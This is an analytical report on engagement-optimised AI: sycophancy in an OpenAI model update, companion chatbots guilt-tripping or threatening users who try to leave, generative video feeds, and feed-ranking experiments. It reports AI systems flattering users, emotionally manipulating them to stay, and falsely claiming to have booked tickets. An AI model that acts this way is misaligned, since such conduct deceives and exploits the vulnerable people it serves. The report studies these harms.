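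This explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, but it is OpenAI's interpretation of its own mistake. The company's account does not include an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

The decision to launch the update is better documented. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to train the model, and people who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in a trial too.

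OpenAI's staff chose the reward that led to flattery, though flattery was not their goal. They also overrode a warning, which they later called the wrong decision. The company promised to test for sycophancy directly and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction, since return visits are as poor a guide to benefit for a chatbot as for a feed.

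### Chatbots that hold on to their users

Companies that sell AI companions have a more direct reason to reward continued use. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Williams and colleagues cite the paper as an example of training a chatbot to maximise engagement. The company chose this goal deliberately, as the paper's title shows.

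Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One case involved a man who died by suicide after conversations with a Chai chatbot, according to his widow. The researchers think the published messages resemble the behaviour in their experiments and could have resulted from Chai's engagement training.

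The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on a resemblance. Companion apps also attract lonely people and have the model play a devoted partner, so harmful conversations might be more common on them even without this training. Testing the suspicion would require comparing how models trained with and without the engagement reward reply to similar users.

More systematic evidence comes from how companion chatbots respond when people try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. It rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest conversations, so the users a companion can try to keep from leaving are often its most engaged.

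The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. The apps responded to 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others mentioned something the user might miss, such as a selfie, or described the character physically holding the user back. GPT-4o wrote the users' side of these conversations, and each farewell came after only four exchanges, so the rate could be higher or lower for people with a long history on an app.

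In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased what people did in a chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The starting amount was presumably small, since most people do little after saying goodbye. The result is still unusually clear evidence of compulsive design, because the users had just said that they wanted to stop. Some stayed out of curiosity and others answered back because they were annoyed, but they did not stay because they were enjoying themselves.

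The tactics also carried a risk for the companies. Participants who recognised the manipulation were more inclined to leave the app for good and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that judged the tactics only by how much they lengthened each session would overlook the customers it lost later.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared extracts from their chats. Many of the companions ended nearly every message with a question. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another said her companion picked fights and blocked her, and that she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more.

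In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.ai threatened to kill himself if the user left. The threat frightened her, even though she knew he was not real. Another user had created the character and based him on someone with a mental illness in a book. The threat could have come from the model acting out the character, from what it had learned by being rewarded for keeping people engaged, or from both.

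Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Their evidence shows what the chatbots wrote but not why. Several participants were not using companion apps. One student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The model may have learned that line from love stories and produced it because he had asked it to act as his girlfriend. The companions also did not always cling. The one on Replika also told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people.

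The sample was small and included people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It still helps distinguish what somebody must have designed from what remains unexplained. A limit on free messages and a notification that a companion misses you are both business decisions. A quarrel that uses up the free messages might come from the company's hidden instructions, from training on engagement, or from the model's imitation of jealous lovers in fiction.

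De Freitas and colleagues hypothesize that companies build in the farewell tactics deliberately because they earn more when people stay. A company could test this by saying the same goodbyes to the same character before and after engagement training, then repeating the test without the character's hidden instructions. If the pleading appeared only after training, the reward was responsible. If it disappeared without the instructions, someone had probably asked for it.

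## Could a superhuman system make media that people cannot resist?

A companion chatbot writes for one person and gets that person's reactions. A generative feed would do the same with video. It would make a clip for a single viewer, record how long she watched, and use that to make the next one. If she stayed for a quarrel between two sisters but swiped away when the music started, the next clip might have the same sisters, a new quarrel and no music. A ranked feed can only choose among existing clips, and the one that would suit her best may never have been made.

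People already run parts of this loop by hand. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Vì sao lên mạng xã hội, lướt một lần là gặp phim*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on AI-made films, describes channel owners who use AI tools to turn one idea into dozens or hundreds of variants, post them, and make more of whatever draws viewers. Advertisers do something similar. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools, and that new ones "help advertisers translate performance data into their creative decisions", according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. A generative feed would automate the step from measuring how viewers respond to making the next clip, separately for each viewer.

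Media would be literally irresistible if no reason could make someone stop watching, and no known medium comes close to that. In the American screen-time experiment, a payment of $2.50 an hour persuaded people to give up 56 minutes a day. This suggests measuring a feed's hold by the payment needed to reduce its use. If people gave up the same time only for $25 an hour, the hold would be ten times as strong by this measure, though they would still put the phone down in an emergency. The useful question is how much a machine could raise the payment needed.

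### The best of a billion clips

Suppose that the appeal of clips to a given viewer follows a bell curve, with most clips near the average and very few far above it. The standard unit of distance from the average is the standard deviation, and about one clip in six is more than one standard deviation above average. The best clip in a library then depends on the library's size as follows:

| Clips to choose from | Expected lead of the best clip over the average, in standard deviations | Gain over the row above |
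|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | |
| A million | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| A billion | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| A trillion | 7.1 | 1.0 |

Each row has a thousand times as many clips as the one before, but the best clip's lead grows by less each time. A platform would need roughly ten billion clips for its best one to have twice the lead of the best in a thousand. Large platforms already choose from huge libraries, so adding many more clips of the same kind would improve the best one only slightly. Real appeal may not follow a bell curve. If a few clips are far better than the rest, larger libraries would keep improving the best clip for longer.

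The table also assumes that the platform can recognise the best clip, but it can only predict each clip's appeal. If predicted and real appeal both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the clip with the highest prediction will lead, on average, by ρ times the figure in the table. With ρ at 0.5, the platform's choice from a billion clips would be about 3 standard deviations above average, slightly worse than the best of a thousand. Better predictions would help this platform far more than a larger library would.

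Generation changes the calculation if the system can build on its successes. Suppose it makes ten clips and keeps the best, which will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in appeal. It then makes ten variants of that clip, which are as appealing as the original on average and vary half as much as ordinary clips. The best variant adds another 0.77 standard deviations. After six rounds of variants, the best clip is more than 6 standard deviations above average, about as appealing as the best of a billion ordinary clips. The system has made only 70 clips by then, fewer than the 720 that someone would see by watching fifteen-second clips for three hours.

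This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that variants keep the winner's appeal. If they keep only a fraction r of its lead, then

lead after the next round = r × current lead + 0.77

and the lead levels off at 0.77 / (1 − r). With r at 0.9, it levels off at 7.7, beyond the best of a trillion. With r at 0.5, it levels off at about 1.5, which is where the first ten clips had already got. Anyone who has watched a sequel knows that copying a success doesn't always preserve what made it work. People who disagree about how strong generated media could become are, in effect, disagreeing about r, and about whether there is some maximum appeal that no clip can exceed.

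### Gulls, neurons and coloured squares

One argument that media could become much more compelling than it is now comes from experiments on birds. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. In experiments that the biologist Niko Tinbergen described in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and elsewhere, chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher offered a giant egg tried to sit on it instead of its own. These preferences evolved among real bills and eggs, where being drawn to exaggerated versions did no harm because there weren't any. Human tastes could have the same weakness, and the strongest stimulus for them may be unlike anything people have made so far.

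Tinbergen was the first to exaggerate gull bills, but people have been exaggerating faces, fights and jokes for centuries, so there may be less room for improvement. A generated clip would have to compete with the most gripping videos that millions of people have made.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, showed that a computer can find exaggerated stimuli by calculation. They used an artificial neural network to predict how sites in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to pictures, then adjusted the pixels of new pictures to make the predicted response as strong as possible. When the monkeys saw these pictures, the sites responded about 40% more strongly than they did to natural images. In the same year, in *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used each neuron's real responses,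 instead of predicted ones, to decide which images to breed from next. This is the generative feed's loop with firing rate in place of watch time, and it also produced images that drew stronger responses than natural ones.

Both experiments show that optimised images can fall outside the range of natural ones and still affect a real brain. But they measured how strongly neurons fired, not whether the monkeys wanted to keep looking, and even a record firing rate doesn't necessarily mean that they did. The neurons respond to features such as shapes and textures, and many of the images that drove them most strongly looked like abstract swirls.

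In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people play simple games, trained a second system to steer the imitation, and then had that system play against new people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two coloured squares in the hope of a reward. The system decided when each square would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. It still got players to choose its target square about 70% of the time, partly by scheduling the other square's rewards for moments when players were unlikely to pick it. In another game, it rearranged a sequence of symbols and increased players' mistakes by almost a quarter.

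The machine did learn to exploit human habits that nobody had described to it. But the stakes were tiny, and players had no reason to prefer one square to the other. Getting people to pick a given square 70% of the time instead of 50% is much easier than keeping someone awake when she wants to sleep.

Newer models predict the brain's response to whole films. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, uses a video's pictures, sound and dialogue to predict the activity a scanner would record across the viewer's brain. It was trained on scans of four people who each watched about 80 hours of television and films. It doesn't predict whether someone will keep watching, but the brain activity it predicts may be connected to that. In *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020) scanned a few dozen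 people as they watched YouTube clips. Activity in two small regions during the opening seconds helped forecast how often and for how long the wider public watched the same clips.

Someone could therefore adjust a video until a model predicted the brain response that goes with long viewing. A large platform may have little reason to do this, because it already records how long hundreds of millions of people watch, and a brain model would only estimate that indirectly. Such models might be more useful to a company with few viewers to learn from.

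### What might hold a viewer back

People get used to things, so a feed that has found something effective can't just keep repeating it. A talking dog is funny the first time and tiresome by the fiftieth. A generative feed could keep changing its clips, but the further it moves from what worked, the less useful its earlier measurements become. Habituation lowers r in the calculation above.

Media that is too compulsive can also drive people away. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users quit an app that becomes too hard to stop using, which limits how compulsive a platform can profitably make it.

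The hours in a day also limit watch time, so it would have to level off eventually even if clips kept getting more appealing. Participants in the screen-time experiment used the tempting apps for roughly two hours and twenty-four minutes a day. Someone awake for sixteen hours could increase that less than sevenfold, even if she gave up work, meals and company. Rival apps would compete for the same hours, possibly with the same tools.

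The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that changing people's beliefs is harder than most of us assume. He says people judge what they hear by what they already think and how much they trust the speaker, and tend to keep their own view when in doubt. He reviews propaganda, political campaigns and advertising, and concludes that mass persuasion usually fails when it goes against what its audience believes. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, seems to have increased antisemitism where it was already strong and backfired where it was not.

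The chatbot experiments partly support Mercier, since most of the change in opinion had disappeared when researchers asked again months later. But his historical cases involve persuaders who sent everyone the same message and could not answer individual objections. They also concern belief, and people can keep watching a clip without believing it. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a limit on persuasion than on compulsion.

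Distrust could lower the appeal of anything a machine makes. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into online groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had one of four AI tools, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies. All four tools made comments longer, and the chat assistant raised the average from about 19 words to 29. But all four also led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants rated the comments as less informative and lower in quality with two of them. Many people described the AI-assisted text as generic or robotic.

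Those complaints are about how the text read, and better models could fix much of that. People may also dislike AI content simply because it is AI, or resent having to work out whether something is AI. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, an analysis from the week the first AI video apps became popular, the writer found an all-AI feed more relaxing than a mixed one because he no longer had to check what was real. If other viewers feel the same, distrust will hurt AI clips most when they appear among human ones.

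The last obstacle is that the predictor makes mistakes. A system that optimises for predicted appeal will also exploit those mistakes, and the harder it optimises, the more of a clip's score may come from them. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors using 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, then asked language models to write answers for the same four levels. When asked for higher-level answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, higher votes were associated more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

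The AI models' answers were almost useless for predicting real popularity. A rule learned from those answers had a correlation of between −0.04 and −0.10 with real popularity, depending on the model. That makes ρ in the earlier calculation about zero, so using the rule to choose the best of a billion clips would gain nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then had software find and rewrite the over-explained passages. The correlation rose but stayed low, at between 0.15 and 0.23. Yet human judges preferred the rewritten answers to matched real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, although they more often judged the real answers to be human-written. So the models' mistake was large but partly correctable. A platform that tested its output on real viewers would have far more data for correcting it, but would also have to show them many failed clips in the process.

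### The Sora experiment

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora, a social network app for AI video. People typed a description to get a short clip, and scrolled through other people's clips. They could also put themselves and their friends into the scenes. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the writer Cal Newport saw the app as TikTok with the "last vestiges of human agency" removed. He also doubted that it would last, partly because of its running costs.

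Sora reached a million downloads in five days although only invited iPhone users could join, according to Sherwood News. It cited data from the tracking company Appfigures, which had iPhone downloads falling from nearly 2.7 million in October to 1.5 million in December. An Android version arrived in November, and combined downloads were about 3.3 million that month and 3.2 million in December, when TikTok had more than 18 million. The steeper fall came after the new year, with monthly downloads down to 1.13 million by February, according to RCTV.

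Continued use is better evidence that an app is compulsive than downloads, which measure curiosity. Sora's daily users peaked at about a million soon after launch and then dropped to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. RCTV also relays an estimate that only 2% of users were still active after seven days and 1% after thirty, and infers that AI video doesn't create habits. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because people had downloaded the app about nine million times by the end of December, and 1% of that is 90,000, far fewer than the several hundred thousand who reportedly still used it daily. But the user counts alone show that most people who tried Sora did not feel compelled to keep using it.

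OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on April 26, and the company set September 24 as the end date for the version that outside developers used, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A planned deal for Disney to license characters and invest $1 billion also collapsed.

Falling use might not be why OpenAI closed Sora. AI companies were short of processing power, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate what it had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI moved Sora's computing capacity to coding and business products because of competition from Anthropic. It also reports copyright trouble and a fear inside the company that low-quality videos would damage the brand. In *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*,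 Tangermann concludes from the same investigation that the shortage of computing capacity was decisive, rather than the size of the bills.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems sure how large Sora's bills were. The Decoder puts them at around $1 million a day. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, puts them at $15 million a day and the app's total revenue at $1.4 million. *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, also gives the higher figure and estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than eleven for each daily user at the peak, while $1 million would pay for fewer than one each. The figures may describe different periods or different costs, but both are large for an app with so little revenue.

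The shortage of computing capacity explains why OpenAI closed the Sora app better than it explains why users had drifted away months before the announcement. If tens of millions of people had been spending hours a day on Sora, OpenAI would also have had a much stronger reason to find the capacity, or to sell advertisements to pay for more.

### AI video everywhere else

Meta launched its own all-AI feed, Vibes, inside its Meta AI app in 2025. At first, it was much less popular than Sora. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) reported in February that Meta was testing it as a separate app. Social Media Today names Brazil and Mexico as the first countries for the separate app and quotes Meta on the feed's "strong early traction", which doesn't indicate how many people watch it.

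Vibes has outlived Sora. Engadget's *Meta's app for creating generative AI minigames is now available* still describes it as a feature of Meta AI, and Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* lists it among Meta's experimental projects. Both articles are about Pocket, a newer Meta app with a scrollable feed of small games that users generate from prompts. Meta evidently still thinks generated feeds are worth trying, but Vibes's survival as one of a rich company's experiments is weak evidence that people find it hard to put down.

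Far more people encounter AI video on ordinary feeds. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts and classed 59% as AI-generated junk. That was about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts, where an earlier Kapwing test identified 104 of the first 500 videos recommended to a new account as AI-made.

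Kapwing's figures describe what a feed recommends before it has any data about the viewer, so an established user's feed may look different. They also don't show that AI clips hold people's attention better than other clips, because they don't include AI's share of new uploads. If AI clips made up 20% of uploads and 59% of recommendations, viewers would presumably be responding to them unusually well. If they made up 80% of uploads, the same 59% would mean they were doing worse than human-made clips and were recommended often only because there were so many of them.

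*Fruit Love Island*, an AI-made parody of a television dating show with talking fruit as the contestants, drew millions of views on TikTok in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *It’s AI vs AI in slop crackdown*. Báo Hà Tĩnh describes a survey of 658 people aged 60 or over, in which those who rated short AI dramas as more absorbing and better tailored to them also reported more addictive viewing. The newspaper points out that the survey can't show that the dramas caused the habit. Lonely or bored viewers might both watch more and feel more absorbed.

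Several platforms have begun to restrict AI video. YouTube removed 130,000 channels of low-quality content in six months and won't pay for mass-produced, repetitive videos, according to Financial Express. In summer 2026, Snap stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Snapchat's Spotlight feed, according to The Decoder's *Snap and LinkedIn are fighting back*. Snap said such videos tended to be low-quality and repetitive, and not what its users typically wanted to see, according to LBC's *Snapchat joins YouTube, LinkedIn and Substack in fight against ‘AI slop’* (2026). A company that earns money from attention would be unlikely to stop recommending clips that reliably held it. But Snap may also have wanted to keep the human creators it needs or protect its reputation, since a clip can raise watch time in the short term while making people think less of the app.

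### What Sora left untested

People thought up the clips on Sora, usually to amuse themselves or their friends, and the app then ranked the results for everyone else. No system studied each viewer and composed the next clip to hold their attention, so Sora was not a generative feed in the sense described at the start of this section. In the app's first weeks, Stratechery reported that fans were spending surprising amounts of time making clips, more than they spent watching them. The fall in use therefore shows mainly that the fun of making videos with a new tool wore off.

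At Sora's prices, no app could have made a profit by generating video for each viewer individually. Three hours of video is 1,080 ten-second clips, which at $1.30 each would cost about $1,400 per viewer per evening. In the invented example at the beginning of this report, three hours of advertisements brought in 15 cents. To break even, the app would have had to show each clip to more than 9,000 people instead of making it for one. Sacra also estimates that each clip took about 40 minutes of a graphics chip's time, so generating video as fast as one viewer watched it would have required about 240 chips running at once.

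Video generation costs would have to fall roughly ten-thousandfold before advertisements could pay for a feed made afresh for every viewer. It would be cheaper to generate only one clip in a hundred, or to change just the opening, voice or ending of a video that thousands of people see. Text is much cheaper still, which is partly why chatbots adapt to each user today and video feeds mostly don't.

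Besides differing in price, a system far stronger than Sora might need fewer failed clips to work out what holds a particular viewer's attention, which would raise ρ. It might also understand why a scene worked and use that to write another that works equally well, which would raise r. The experiments on neurons and coloured squares make these gains plausible but don't show how large they would be. Greater intelligence would not give viewers more hours in the day, and it could offset habituation only as long as there was something new to offer.

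The average viewer's resistance may also be a poor guide to the risk. In the screen-time experiment, a minority of participants lost far more time than the rest. Even if most people found a generated feed mildly amusing and deleted it after a week, as they did with Sora, people like that minority could still spend several more hours a day on it. Those extra hours would barely show up in download charts or total user numbers.

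## How good is the argument that the harm is human misuse?

If a generated feed did take several more hours a day from a minority of its viewers, somebody would have chosen its objective and somebody would be selling the advertisements. Many people think this settles where the harm comes from. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has no interest of its own in anyone's attention.
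2. People choose its objective, deploy it and profit from it.
3. Those people can observe the harm and change the objective.
4. So the harm is theirs.

Calling the harm human misuse can mean that people are to blame for it or that it started with their choices. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase is to blame when a tenant falls through it, although he never chose the fall. A company may likewise be to blame for what its feed does without having chosen it. The claim that the harm started with people's choices is stronger, because it means that they wanted the harm, or knew about it and carried on. The premises support the claim about blame much better than this one.

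### The danger Chollet described

The best-known advocate of this view is François Chollet. In March 2018, news broke that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained information on 50 million Facebook users. That week, in the Twitter thread *Please show some conscience*, Chollet (2018) argued that the loss of privacy was a smaller problem than Facebook's power to both measure what its users did and control what they saw. Anyone with both powers can run a loop: observe people, adjust what they see, and repeat until they think or behave as intended.

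Chollet thought this required no superintelligent or self-aware AI. He saw the poor quality of existing AI as the main obstacle. He wrote that the whole industry targeted advertisements with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, until 2015, and that the bots hostile states used to sway opinion had little or no AI in them. He expected both to improve.

The following week he published an essay called "What Worries Me About AI". On his website, Chollet summarizes it as advice to developers not to use AI to manipulate their users, but to give it to them as a tool for gaining more control over their circumstances. Four months earlier, he had argued in another essay that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding. His focus on the people in charge is consistent with his doubt that machines will escape their control.

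In Chollet's loop, somebody is trying to produce a particular result, such as a change in how people vote. A feed that maximises watch time has no such aim, and any effect it has on opinions is a side effect. The loop therefore describes deliberate steering by a company or a government better than it describes a girl who can't put her phone down. Chollet also objected to feeds that keep people scrolling, and Nautilus quotes him as saying that Facebook's feed "seeks to maximally waste your time".

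Chollet's claim that Facebook effectively controlled people's political beliefs now looks too strong. When researchers switched off Facebook's ranking during the 2020 election, users' political attitudes did not detectably change. But Chollet was talking about many years of exposure, and the experiments have lasted months at most. His claim that ordinary AI might be enough to have some effect has better support, since academics have since used a language model and a browser extension to shift people's feelings about the opposing political party.

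VentureBeat cautioned readers that Chollet worked for Google, a rival of Facebook. The journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but pointed out that Google also exploited AI with little transparency. Chollet replied that essentially nothing about the threat applied to Google. But Google owns YouTube, and Google's AI researchers had been rebuilding YouTube's recommender since 2015. Chollet also complained of "morally bankrupt leadership" at Facebook, but bad character can't be the whole explanation if a company he admired was building much the same thing.

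Others have made parts of the same case. Simon DeDeo, who runs a laboratory on social minds at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nautilus that Facebook was designed to make money, not to improve its users or their social groups. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that week that he was responsible for what happened on the platform. But he was answering for a data breach, and accepting responsibility for a harm doesn't mean admitting that he chose it.

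### A system with nothing to gain

The philosopher Shannon Vallor defends something close to the first premise in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She argues that today's AI systems feel nothing, want nothing and have no sense of their place in the world, so she objects to calling them "superhuman". Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning every human. Superman, by contrast, loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely.

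Vallor objects to what the word "superhuman" implies about people, so her objection doesn't conflict with the finding that chatbots out-argue debaters. She fears that if beating people at tasks counts as being more than human, people will come to see themselves as slow machines and value their own agency less. She says employers have treated workers as inefficient machines since the Industrial Revolution, and that AI is "just a new excuse to do it". She doesn't discuss feeds, but her point applies to them too, because people who complain that "the algorithm" wants their time overlook the managers who want it.

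At a conference in 2023, Vallor put her objection to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. He saw no reason why silicon could not perform the same computations. The misuse argument requires only that X's ranking model doesn't care how people spend their evenings, which could be true even if Bengio is right about what machines might one day do.

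Even so, if a system has no interests, we can't sensibly blame it, but that doesn't show that people chose what it did. A river has no interests, and it can flood a town without anyone choosing the flood. The chatbot that learned to tell customers it had booked their tickets presumably had no interests either, and nobody planned its false claims.

### Malice, profit and carelessness

People use the word "misuse" for three kinds of conduct, and an accuser has to prove something different for each.

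| Conduct | How the people involved stand to the harm | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as propaganda or fraud | They intend it | That they chose the harmful objective |
| Knowing pursuit of profit | They have seen it and carry on | That they profited, knew of the harm and could have changed the objective |
| Negligence | They have not seen it but should have | That they could have discovered the harm and prevented it |

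The misuse argument is easiest to make when someone intends the harm, as when a swindler tells a chatbot to befriend pensioners and ask them for money. Because he planned the harm, blaming him doesn't require proof that he could observe it. It doesn't require proof that he profited either, and plenty of propagandists lose money. If all harm from persuasive media were like this, the misuse argument would be very hard to rebut.

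The case against a company that pursues profit despite the harm depends on all of the premises about people. The advertising motive is well known. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, the aim of keeping users entertained is too general for software to use in choosing the next post, so engineers have to translate it into something measurable. But a company can have that motive and choose a measure without knowing about a harm. The accuser also has to show that particular people had seen evidence of the harm and had the authority to act, which is why internal company documents shown at trial matter so much.

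Negligence falls outside the earlier definition of misuse. The well-meaning managers in Kleinberg and colleagues' model take heavy use as a sign of happy users, so they have neither chosen a harm nor knowingly accepted one. Stretching the word "misuse" to include them makes the argument cover many more cases, but weakens its conclusion to the claim that they ought to have prevented the harm.

### What happens when someone changes the objective

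Operators can change what a feed optimises, since even outsiders have done so with browser extensions. It is less clear whether the change removes the harm, and several teams have tested this.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed, then asked the user about each tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, and users wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones.

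Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the same set of about twenty tweets per user. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the team detected no improvement over Twitter's ranking in how readers felt about their opponents. Many people apparently don't mind seeing their opponents insulted, even on reflection.

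Hostility fell much further when the team broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. That rule adds a goal that somebody other than the user has to choose. The team never showed either feed to anyone live, so they could not measure how much engagement would fall. Twitter's own ranking had also picked about half the tweets available to the team, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

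Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did measure a drawback in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. In a second study of 6,488 people, they compared the two models' recommendations among the 2,504 people for whom the models disagreed. The model of actual wants was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal, while the other more often chose tips on personal finance.

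When the researchers recommended the article people actually wanted, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when they recommended the article people ideally wanted. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, but they felt better off for having read them, thought their time was better spent, and said they would pay 19% more for the service. A company that chose its recommendation model by counting clicks would therefore have chosen the one that served its users less well.

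The 12-point gap may not be a good guide to the cost on a real platform. The researchers told participants that they had to read something, and the only alternative to the recommended article was one picked at random. In the end, everyone read the recommended article. On a phone, they could have closed the app. It is also much easier to say you would pay for a service than to pay for it.

Piccardi's team ran a ten-day experiment on X in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's live feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, and the extension moved posts with at least four. Pushing these posts down for a week left people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while adding more of them left people 2.48 degrees colder. While people were using the feed,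 their anger also fell by about five points out of 100 when the posts were pushed down and rose by about as much when more were added, but the researchers could not detect this effect after the experiment.

Accounts differ on whether cleaner feeds made people use X less. The first version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's later article, *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with them at slightly higher rates. Cleaner feeds probably did reduce use of X, but only by a small amount.

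### Six months on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they changed what 9,386 Americans saw when using Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. They tried five rankings, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

- One promoted posts that a Google classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
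- One did the same and also demoted insults and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics.

An index of polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Adding news and demoting outrage lowered the index most, but each by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Fewer than half of the participants completed the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on the ranking.

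Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. The rise on X weakens a common defence of engagement ranking, that a company's business requires a hostile feed, because a less hostile feed kept people there for longer. The defence still has some support, since the ranking based on appeal to both parties significantly reduced time on X.

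As an unintended effect of the new rankings, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, or that the new posts displaced ones people cared about. Participants' wellbeing did not detectably change.

The size of the fall, 0.027 standard deviations, depends on how much harm the old ranking was doing, so a small fall doesn't by itself show that the objective hardly matters. If ranking causes only a little of the hostility between parties, even a ranking that causes none can reduce it only a little. The extension also didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and it couldn't affect what publishers chose to write. Publishers and politicians adapted to Facebook's 2018 weights, so they would presumably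 adapt to better ones too.

These experiments provide very little evidence about compulsion. Saving 22 seconds a day doesn't help someone who loses two hours, and none of the five rankings was meant to reduce compulsive use. Giving people back their time would also be far more expensive than making their feeds less hostile. At ten advertisements an hour and half a cent each, losing 22 seconds a day from each of 100 million users would cost about $11 million a year. If each user instead regained the 48 minutes a day that the American screen-time experiment attributed to self-control problems, the loss across all their apps would be about $1.5 billion a year. A company can reduce hostility and keep nearly all of its revenue, but it loses advertising sales for every hour it returns to a compulsive user. The profit motive therefore explains a failure to reduce compulsion much better than a failure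 to reduce hostility.

### Who gains when persuasion is cheap?

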